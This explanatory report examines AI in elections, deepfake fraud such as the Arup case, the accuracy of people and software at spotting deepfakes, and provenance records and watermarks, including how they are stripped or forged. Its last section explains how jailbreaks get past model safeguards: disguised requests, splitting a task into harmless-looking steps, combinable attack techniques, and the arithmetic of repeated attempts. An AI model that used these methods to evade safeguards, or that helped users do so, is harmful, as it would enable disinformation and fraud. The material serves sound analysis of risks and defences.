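Cheaper production doesn't refute the sceptics by itself, because making more fakes does no more harm if nobody sees them. But it can help fakes reach an audience by letting people make many versions. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, told Xinhua that people can get past moderation by altering a post slightly each time until some versions get through. Ferrara similarly says that someone who can produce thousands of variations can test them and keep the one that spreads.

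Campaigns can also buy an audience. The demand argument describes people who seek out falsehoods that suit their views, but a television advertisement reaches whoever is watching. The $187 million spent in 2026 paid for the distribution that the sceptics think is scarce. Their other point, that people are hard to persuade, is better supported and still applies to these viewers.

Jackson and Conroy found that even experts who were sceptical about the effect of a single dramatic deepfake worried about two situations. In a local race, there may be no newspaper left to debunk the fake. In an emergency, rumours arrive before reliable reports, and a fake might only have to provoke a small group, such as an armed militia. Neither situation requires many people to change their minds. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate a candidate whether or not viewers think they are real. Cara Hunter, a politician in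 Northern Ireland, was targeted with such images during an election campaign in 2022.

Chatbots raise a different problem because people who ask them neutral questions aren't looking for falsehoods. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for advice on whom to support. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that about 92% to 95% of chatbots' answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish.

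But people can get an answer from AI without choosing a chatbot. In a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about two in five voters had already received election details through an AI summary in their search results, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source, according to Xinhua. NPR and NewsGuard found the weaker answers about foreign propaganda in these summaries. An accuracy of 95% on polling hours is good, but a new rumour about a candidate is much more likely to fall into a data void.

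A chatbot can also respond to objections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model instructed to promote one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements in earlier experiments. The model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The participants had volunteered to have these conversations, and a campaign would struggle to get ordinary voters to do the same. Still, text that responds to the reader's objections seems to be more persuasive than a video that can't, so the realism of fakes may not be the main concern.

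### Fraud needs only one believer

The sceptics' argument hardly applies to fraud. The victim doesn't already want to believe the false story, and the fraud can succeed even if the fake wouldn't persuade people on average.

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video meeting in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes. Ferrara explains that the criminals had made the deepfakes from publicly available video and voice recordings, and that they went back to sending ordinary instructions once the employee accepted the meeting as real. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million ($25 million).

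A crude fake would probably not have worked here, because the written message had already made the employee suspicious. Seeing familiar faces removed the doubt. The Pelosi video was crude but worked on viewers who had no money at stake and no reason to check. Ferrara's explanation is that companies had treated a recognisable face and voice as proof of identity, which was reasonable while faking them was expensive. A rule that staff must confirm large transfers by calling a known number would have stopped the fraud even if nobody could tell the video was fake.

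The total cost of deepfake fraud is much harder to estimate. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. About $2.8 billion of this came from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The Arup fraud was a scheme of this type, but many others involve only a hacked or imitated email account, so the $2.8 billion is not an estimate of deepfake losses. It also omits losses that victims never reported, including those of companies that would rather absorb a loss than publicise it.

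Larger figures are often forecasts. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That projection covers fraud that AI makes easier in any way, including through better-written emails, so it is not an estimate of losses from deepfakes alone. Complaints often can't establish whether a deepfake was used, because victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was a clone or a good impressionist.

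## Can people or software tell a deepfake from a real recording?

People are usually somewhat better than chance at telling a deepfake from a real recording, though the margin varies a lot between experiments. Software can do much better if its training data included fakes from the same generator, but otherwise it often does badly. Even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if a platform ran it on every upload, because genuine uploads far outnumber deceptive fakes. The same detector can still be quite useful to an investigator with one suspicious file.

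### How often people get it right

Researchers usually show people about as many real items as fakes, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Results for still images vary widely. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, who scored below 50% on images. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones. For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%.

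Fake voices seem to be harder to tell from real ones than fake faces are. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 young adults on both. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54.0% of the voices, and being good at one hardly predicted being good at the other.

Listeners did a little better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), where 300 people recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and were asked, with no mention of AI, whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. This second test is closer to a fraudulent phone call, because someone who hears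 a colleague's voice doesn't normally wonder whether it is synthetic.

Results for video vary about as much as those for images. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged 76% of the videos correctly, and they were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real ones. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of people speaking. The fakes came from seven recent video generators. *As Good as a Coin Toss* tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video in a format resembling a social media feed, and their overall accuracy was 51.2%.

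| Study | Material | People | Share of fakes they called fake | Share of real items they called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 195 | 72% | 21% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | About 118 | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Mixed | 1,276 | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Viewers were better at spotting fakes than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. These viewers called 24% of real clips "fake", so if they couldn't tell the difference, they would have called 24% of fakes "fake" too. They managed more than twice that. By the same measure, the coin-toss result is about as bad as it sounds, since people called fakes "fake" hardly more often than they did real items. In the silent-video test, viewers couldn't distinguish one generator's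 fakes from real clips. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, they identified only 25.2% of the results as fake.

Sound and familiarity with the speaker probably help people spot deepfakes. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, an older set of experiments, people correctly identified 87% of deepfaked presidential speeches and 85% of real ones. When the synthetic voices were better, people identified 72% of the fakes.

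None of these experiments closely matches ordinary life. The participants generally knew that some items were fake, which should have made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. But they had to judge from the item alone, while a person at home can look up where a video came from.

### Newer fakes and better-trained viewers

Newer generators have not consistently made fake faces harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, participants who saw one face at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, from 2020, compared with about 78% with the image generator in GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer generators gave faces a polished, idealised look that people noticed, whereas StyleGAN2's mistakes were small and local. Most earlier face studies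 used StyleGAN2 or similar systems, which may partly explain why Stockner's pooled average is so low.

This is only mildly reassuring. The GPT-5 faces date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released a newer image generator. The researchers also used the pictures as the models produced them, while a forger can generate fifty and post the most convincing one.

Training helps, especially if it covers the right generator. Guo and colleagues trained participants with a short video and practice questions. Those who learned about the specific flaws of GPT-5's faces improved their accuracy on them from 82% to 94%. A general course made no significant difference for those faces and lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion's from 88% to 81%. Accuracy had not declined significantly five months later. However, someone looking at a suspicious picture online rarely knows which generator might have made it.

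Training can also simply make people call more things fake. But Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found that a 30-minute session raised the accuracy of 32 US intelligence analysts by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because they called fewer real photographs fake. Because the sample was so small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

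### How a detector reaches a verdict

Developers train a software detector on many files labeled as real or synthetic. The detector learns statistical patterns that distinguish the two groups, such as irregularities in texture, in the frequencies that make up an image, or in movement from one frame to the next. It then gives each new file a score, which is higher the more the file resembles the synthetic examples, and flags the file as fake if the score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would flag a file that scores 0.6.

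A detector's true-positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine files it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files, so neither rate alone is enough to judge a detector.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector's scores separate fakes from genuine files across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% means the scores are no better than chance. Below 50%, the detector tends to score genuine files higher than fakes.

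A detector can have a decent AUC and still give bad verdicts. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial detectors on political videos. Hive Moderation had the highest AUC, 78%, but its verdicts were right only 44.5% of the time because it labeled about two-thirds of the fakes as real. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but a user with a single video of unknown authenticity has no good way to choose a threshold.

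### From the laboratory to social media

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early large test of existing detectors on deepfakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that on this test, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC compared with older test sets, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

Lin and colleagues also tested detectors on political material, using 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic detector had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Detectors from a US government research programme did worse, and one of them classified more than 99% of the fake images as real. The programme had ended, and the researchers suspect that nobody was updating its software.

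Commercial tools did much better on images. Four of the nine had an AUC above 94%, and the most accurate, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. Four others were right less than 65% of the time, although several companies in this market advertise accuracy of 98% or 99%. *VendorBench-100* (2026) also notes that real-world results fall well short of vendors' marketing. On video, no commercial detector exceeded 78% in either AUC or accuracy. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had an AUC of 85% on the same videos, possibly because it could look up what others had written about them. That would not help with a fake too new for anyone to have written about.

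Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on deepfakes they had made for the test. The detectors' AUCs fell from between 76% and 94% on an older collection of face swaps and animated faces to between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The new clips never circulated online, so changes made to files by social media platforms can't explain the drop.

### Why the scores fall

Much of the problem is old training data. All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, while the new generators create the entire scene. Shykula and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the best detector on clips from just one new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on clips from xAI's Grok Imagine, and from 77% to 96% on clips from Google's Veo. But the detector didn't improve on Kling, and it got worse on some clips from LTX. Retraining on LTX instead lowered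 the average across all the generators. So newer examples can help a great deal, but developers can't easily predict which ones will.

Social media platforms compress and resize uploads, and users crop or screenshot them, which can erase the faint patterns that detectors rely on. Most of the images that Lin and colleagues collected were 720p or lower. Compressing and blurring them further made little difference to most detectors' scores, probably because the images had already been degraded in these ways.

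Partial edits are harder to detect than wholly synthetic pictures, according to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), because most of the file is genuine. Many detectors specialise in faces, but a political fake may have no face to examine, showing instead a burning flag or a protest from above. One commercial tool in Lin and colleagues' test rejected pictures in which it found no face or only a very small one.

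Even the genuine examples in training sets can be unrepresentative. Laboratory collections contain many celebrity portraits and well-lit faces looking straight at the camera, so a detector may learn little about ordinary people in poor light. Audio detectors must handle different languages, accents, ages and recording equipment. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of synthetic speech, detectors had a perfect AUC on recordings like their training data but only 25% on unfamiliar ones, often classifying genuine speech as fake. Individual listeners had an AUC of about 75%.

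All of this can happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. Attackers can also alter a fake slightly until it passes, and Microsoft cites research in which such attacks cut the share of fakes detected to below 30% in some cases. Developers can train a detector on these altered fakes too. In Microsoft's own experiments, that reduced the attacks' success rate from 41% to 2%, though this is little evidence of how the detector would handle an attack the developers haven't thought of.

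### What happens with a million uploads

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 files to a platform, and 10,000 of them are deceptive fakes. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other files would flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 other files, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. These figures are invented, but when fakes are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags because even a low error rate applies to a very large number of files.

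The platform could raise the detector's threshold. If the detector then caught only 60% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real recordings, it would produce 6,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. A little over half of the flags would be correct, but 4,000 fakes would get through instead of 1,000.

Or a person could check each flagged file. Much depends on how they check. If reviewers only looked at the files, and were as accurate as the viewers in the silent-video test, they would confirm about 4,700 of the 9,000 fakes and wrongly confirm about 11,900 genuine files. About 28% of the confirmed flags would be right, and the platform would now catch less than half of all the fakes. Reviewers who traced each file to its source and were right 95% of the time would do far better, confirming 8,550 fakes and 2,475 genuine files, so that about 78% would be right. At five minutes a file,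 though, they would need almost 4,900 hours. (Both calculations assume that reviewers find the flagged files no harder than any others.)

The harm from false flags also depends on how the platform responds. If it automatically deleted flagged files, the original detector would cause it to remove 49,500 legitimate posts. Putting the files in a queue instead would mainly take up reviewers' time.

Published tests often provide little information about the false-positive rate, which matters most here. Only about 32 of the 232 images in Lin and colleagues' collection were genuine, so wrongly flagging one of them as fake would change the measured rate by about three percentage points. Such a test can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 0.5%. The shortage of genuine images also makes crude methods look accurate. A program that called every image fake would have been right 86% of the time. Only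 four of the nine commercial tools did better, and none did better than the same approach on video.

### A detector in an investigator's hands

A larger share of a detector's flags are right when it tests only files that already look suspicious. Suppose a fact-checking team receives 1,000 such files and half are fake. The original detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 25, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

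The best case for detectors comes largely from Microsoft's report, which recommends them for forensic experts who know how to question a result and how the tools fail. The report's guess is that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them. Detectors are also the main technical option for fakes from open-weight models, because those fakes may carry no watermark or provenance record. Newsrooms already use such software, and the examples in *FAccT-Checked* (2026) include a verification browser extension from the news agency AFP.

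Software and people also make different mistakes. The LTX clips that hardly any viewers recognised as fake were among the easier ones for several detectors, with AUCs of around 80%. Viewers caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, but eight of the nine detectors had an AUC below 50% on them. *Is this real?* found that software did better than people on images but worse on videos. An investigator who uses both therefore has a better chance of judging a recording correctly than one who relies on either alone, although *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) warns that a wrong answer from the software can lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

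A "no fake found" result needs particular care. In the fact-checkers' example, 50 of the 525 files the detector passed would be fake, almost one in ten. On the platform, only about one in a thousand passed files would be fake. Microsoft worries that the better a detector gets, the more people will trust it when it misses something.

When the stakes are high, people usually need other evidence to settle whether an image or recording is real. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains until it had completed safety inspections, delaying 32 services. A detector might have indicated that the picture was probably fake, but that would not have been certain enough to justify running trains over the bridge without an inspection.

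Detectors are weakest at proving that a recording is genuine. Microsoft describes a trick in which someone uses an AI tool to make a near-identical copy of a real photograph, then runs the copy through a detector. The detector correctly identifies the copy as AI-generated, and the person can use that result to dismiss the original. Microsoft concludes that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

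## Do watermarks and provenance records survive once a file is shared?

A provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file, usually disappears when someone screenshots the file or uploads it to social media. A watermark is part of the picture or sound and survives most everyday editing, though a determined attacker can probably remove it. Either helps a viewer only if somebody reads it and displays the result, which platforms have often failed to do.

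### What a provenance record contains

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls its records Content Credentials. Each consists of a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

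When a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera records details such as its model and the time in the manifest. It then adds a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it was calculated from, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the key to the camera's maker. If the photographer later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a signed record of the crop. An AI image generator follows the same steps, but its manifest records that AI made the picture, and the AI company usually signs it.

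To check the file, a viewer opens it in a validator, often a website. The validator recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate. If someone altered the protected part of the file after it was signed, the hashes won't match.

A valid signature shows that the signed statements haven't changed. It can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is genuine, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. A photograph of a staged riot would get a valid signature, just as a photograph of a real one would.

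### How the record gets lost

The manifest is stored in the file but isn't part of the picture. A screenshot makes a new file from the pixels on the screen, so it doesn't include the manifest. Most platforms convert uploads into new, smaller files, and this often removes the attached data. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the same Sora video kept or lost its credentials depending on how the user saved it.

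In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. All eight stripped the credentials, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and it did so in the clip's description, where few people would see it.

Viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing provenance record, because most genuine photographs never had one and a fake may have lost its own when it was shared.

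### Valid signatures on false pictures

Provenance records that survive sharing can still be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made every validator reject the signature. Months later, an Adobe validator still reported it as valid, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither result showed the revocation. The C2PA rules make checking for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for privacy.

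The researchers also changed the displayed date of one picture and the location of another, and the validators detected neither change. The second picture came from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the location outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later. Signatures can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

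Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporate some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Better rules could fix most of these faults, but screenshots would still lose the provenance record, however good the cryptography is.

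### A signal in the pixels

Google's SynthID puts the watermark in the image itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network, the encoder, that slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a second that learns to detect the change. Google trains both on cropped, compressed or otherwise altered images so that the detector learns to find the watermark after ordinary editing. The training also limits how visible the change is. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it normally copies the watermark too.

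The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify which company's model made the image. Google's version for outside partners holds 136 bits. A longer payload makes the watermark either more visible or easier to damage, so it can't hold anything like a full editing history. But it can hold enough to reconnect a file with a fuller provenance record stored elsewhere, so the two methods work well together. OpenAI now uses both on its images.

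In August, Google made the visible logo on its AI pictures optional but kept the invisible SynthID watermark mandatory, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. That probably explains why the pictures Gemini made for the Brennan Center in October lacked the logo.

### How many matching bits are enough?

A watermark detector needs a threshold for how much of a damaged mark must remain to count as a match. *The Stable Signature* (2023), for example, describes an older watermark for image generators that uses a 48-bit signature. The software reads 48 bits from an image and counts how many match it.

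In an unmarked image, each of the 48 bits should match about half the time, so around 24 will match. If the software accepts any image with at least 41 matches, the chance of it accepting an unmarked one is roughly 3 in ten million, because only about 87.8 million of the 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings have that many matches.

The software read 99% of the bits correctly on unedited marked images, 92% after a combination of cropping, brightening and mild compression, and 88% after strong compression. At 88%, a marked image has about 42 matching bits on average, so many images fall below the 41 required. The software can accept fewer matches, but then more unmarked images pass as marked by chance.

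| Matches required | Unmarked images accepted | Marks missed at 92% | Marks missed at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5% | 21% |
| 38 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 36 | 4 in 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

A platform that checks 100 million unmarked images would get about 31 false alarms if it required 41 matches, and about 36,000 if it required 36 matches.

The columns for missed marks are calculated as if every bit in every image were equally likely to survive, which is roughly right. With a stricter threshold, meant to accept only one unmarked image in a billion, *The Stable Signature* detected 65% of images after the combined edits, compared with the 66% predicted by the same arithmetic. For images cropped to a tenth of their area, it detected 84%, compared with a predicted 91%. Some images, such as those with very uniform backgrounds, are harder to mark.

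The false-alarm column depends on the coin-toss assumption, which is less reliable. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 random signatures for this type of mark on several collections of unmarked images, at a threshold that should have flagged 1% of them. The average across signatures was within that limit, but on the worst collection, about 12% of the signatures flagged more than 1.5% of the images. Images of the same kind share features, and an unlucky signature may match what the software reads from them. A company normally uses one signature for everything, so if it has picked a bad one, it could get too many false alarms even though the average across signatures is acceptable.

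A much stricter threshold eliminated the bad signatures in these tests, and the software still detected 99.9% of marked images. It would presumably miss a larger share of marked images that had been edited, for the reason shown in the table.

Dao and colleagues also tested a text version of SynthID. When they set its threshold using ordinary web text, it flagged more than a third of unmarked computer code on average. They didn't test Google's image detector, but it also relies on example images to choose its threshold, so I would be cautious about its advertised false-alarm rate on unusual material such as scans or medical images.

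### How much editing a watermark survives

SynthID is much more robust than the 48-bit mark. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edits, including rotation, filters and text overlays. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks on average across the edits, compared with about 91% for the best rival. When the researchers combined several edits at their most severe settings, SynthID's detector found about 98%. Google was testing its own product, and the tests covered ordinary editing rather than attacks.

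The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed an AI image when someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's new detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta, which uses a different watermark called Content Seal, said heavy cropping may remove the signal.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that no watermark can survive every change that preserves an output's quality. The proof assumes that an attacker can judge whether an altered output is still good, and can make small changes that often keep it good and eventually lead to very different outputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which watermark the company uses. To avoid false alarms, a watermark must appear in only a small share of all possible good outputs,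 which leaves many equally good ones without it. Someone who wants a fake picture of ballot stuffing can use any of these that looks convincing.

The theorem doesn't establish that removing a mark is cheap or easy in practice, and the paper's experiments used watermarks older than SynthID. The paper argues that weaker watermarks are still worth having, partly because they make misinformation more expensive and less convenient to produce. That seems right to me, since most people who share an AI picture will never try to remove its watermark.

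### Forged marks on genuine pictures

An attacker may prefer to add a watermark rather than remove one. If someone puts an AI watermark on a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe, a detector will flag it as AI-generated. The politician can then dismiss the photograph as fake, with what looks like technical proof.

Gowal and colleagues treat forgery and removal as the two main threats to SynthID. They train the encoder to make each mark specific to its image, so that a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work on another. They also suggest that a company keep a database of compact descriptions of the images it has generated. A detector could then require both a valid mark and a database match, and a real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second test. But the company would have to store a lot of data, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

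Public access to a detector makes both kinds of attack easier because attackers can use it to check their work. *The Stable Signature* reports that an attacker who obtained the detection software could replace one signature with another. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the software on their own servers and limiting how often anyone can query it, but these restrictions make it less useful to a newsroom or platform with thousands of files to check.

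### Finding the right detector

For most of 2026, anyone checking a suspicious picture for a watermark had to guess which company's tool had made it. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) explained that Gemini recognised only watermarks from Google's own tools. OpenAI had also adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, but people had to check OpenAI's images on a separate OpenAI site.

In August, the human rights group WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for public detectors from 13 companies that seemed to be covered by new disclosure laws. Indicator reported that seven had no dedicated detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own tool.

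Google opened a public SynthID site in October. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a way to check for content from Google and its partners. The site covered four companies at launch and barred bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). More companies may follow, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners.

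A shared detector saves people from checking several sites, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI. The picture may come from a company outside the scheme, or an edit may have damaged the mark. OpenAI's tool sensibly gives no verdict when it finds no signal.

### What platforms show their users

Few people will run a picture from their feed through a detector, so most depend on the platform to read the mark and add a label. Platforms have promised this for years. Fortune (2024) reported in May that TikTok would automatically label AI content made with other companies' tools if it carried Content Credentials.

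In October 2025, Indicator tested platforms' promises to label AI content by publishing 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but none of the other AI videos, 17 months after its labelling announcement. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the provenance data but sometimes use it only internally.

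A second audit, in March 2026, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that labelling depended on the generator, the uploading device and the platform.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Labelling worked badly for images from Meta AI, partly because Meta marked them with a different kind of metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of them, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, so it knew about the standard.

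Both audits used content the auditors made themselves with well-known tools. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked instead at AI images that other people had posted. About half of those in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but the sample was only 13 posts. Platforms may have improved since new disclosure laws took effect in California and the EU in August 2026.

### How the losses multiply

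A label reaches the viewer only if every step works. Suppose 70% of fakes get a mark when someone makes them, 50% of those marks survive sharing, platforms read 60% of the surviving marks, and they display a label for 80% of the marks they read. Out of 1,000 fakes:

- 700 have a mark at the start.
- 350 still have it after sharing.
- Platforms read the mark on 210.
- Viewers see a label on 168.

The total is about 17%, although no single step loses more than half. These shares are illustrative, and the real ones vary by tool and platform. In this calculation, helping marks survive sharing would make the most difference. Displaying a label for every mark that platforms read would raise the total only to 21%, while it would double to about 34% if every mark survived. Watermarks could provide much of that larger gain if platforms read them in addition to the attached records.

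The result would probably be worse than 17% for deliberate deception, because the deceiver can choose a tool that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model, or try to damage the mark before posting. Labels would then appear mostly on harmless pictures, and some viewers might assume that unlabeled pictures are real.

### Careless users and honest sources

Marks work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. Many people share AI pictures without hiding their origin, and some of those pictures later mislead others who don't know it. In a small test by NewsGuard, Gemini identified all five Google-made images, even though they no longer had their visible watermarks.

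A positive result from a watermark check is also more trustworthy than one from a detector that relies on appearance. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 uploads are deceptive fakes. Suppose 3,500 of those fakes still have a watermark, and the watermark software finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the 990,000 files that aren't deceptive fakes. About 78% of its flags would be right, compared with 15% for the ordinary detector, but it would miss 6,500 fakes, while the ordinary detector missed only 1,000. It would also flag any harmless AI pictures that carry the mark, so somebody would still have to judge which ones were deceptive.

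Provenance records are more useful to people who want others to believe them. A newspaper accused of publishing a fake can produce the signed original from the photographer's camera, and anyone can compare it with the disputed version. This can work even if every copy on social media has lost its record, because the newspaper needs only one intact original. But validators need to become more reliable before such a comparison would settle a court case.

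## How well do a model's safeguards hold against a determined user?

The strongest safeguards now stop most known jailbreaks, and an expert may need several hours to find a new one, but breaking some other leading models costs less than $300. These results come from tests involving weapons and hacking, the areas where companies set the strictest safeguards. Safeguards against deceptive articles and images are weaker. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

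### Why refusals fail

A model learns to refuse from examples, and nobody can supply an example of every way to ask for something forbidden. Developers also can't simply remove the underlying skill. A model that can write a realistic news report about a real flood can write one about an invented flood, and novelists and people planning emergency drills need it to be able to do that.

A model's ability to recognise a falsehood also offers little protection. Just before the 2024 US elections, Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, tested three chatbots on 50 false claims about politics and health. In 149 of 150 cases, they called the claim false or declined to answer. But when Schlicht disguised the purpose of the request, the chatbots still wrote articles promoting some of these claims, GPT-4o most often.

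Besides the conflicting aims and narrow safety training that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers exploit weaknesses in the system around the model. A filter is often a smaller model than the one it guards, so it may misinterpret a request that the main model interprets correctly. Users can also divide a harmful job into steps that each look harmless, and spread them over several conversations or accounts. Attackers can combine techniques too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which fit together in more than 100 million ways, too many for any company to block one by one.

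### One attempt or a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. It can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is, because a real attacker can keep trying.

Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds 1% of the time, which is close to the rate at which safeguards failed in OpenAI's test of its main image model. If attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For n attempts with a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, it reaches 95% after 300 attempts.

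The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found in its November update that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be only about 7% per attempt, so reporting just that figure would make the same safeguard sound far more reassuring.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. If a model always complies with 1% of forbidden requests and never complies with the rest, someone who repeats a randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Correlation can also help the attacker. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so someone who has found one can expect most later attempts to succeed. Determined users also learn from refusals, which raises their success rate.

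Account bans also reduce a persistent user's chance of success. Suppose the success rate is still 1%, but each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban. The chance of succeeding before being banned is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many times the user is willing to try. Someone who can open new accounts would need about six on average to succeed, so the protection bans offer depends on how well the company can stop the same person from signing up again.

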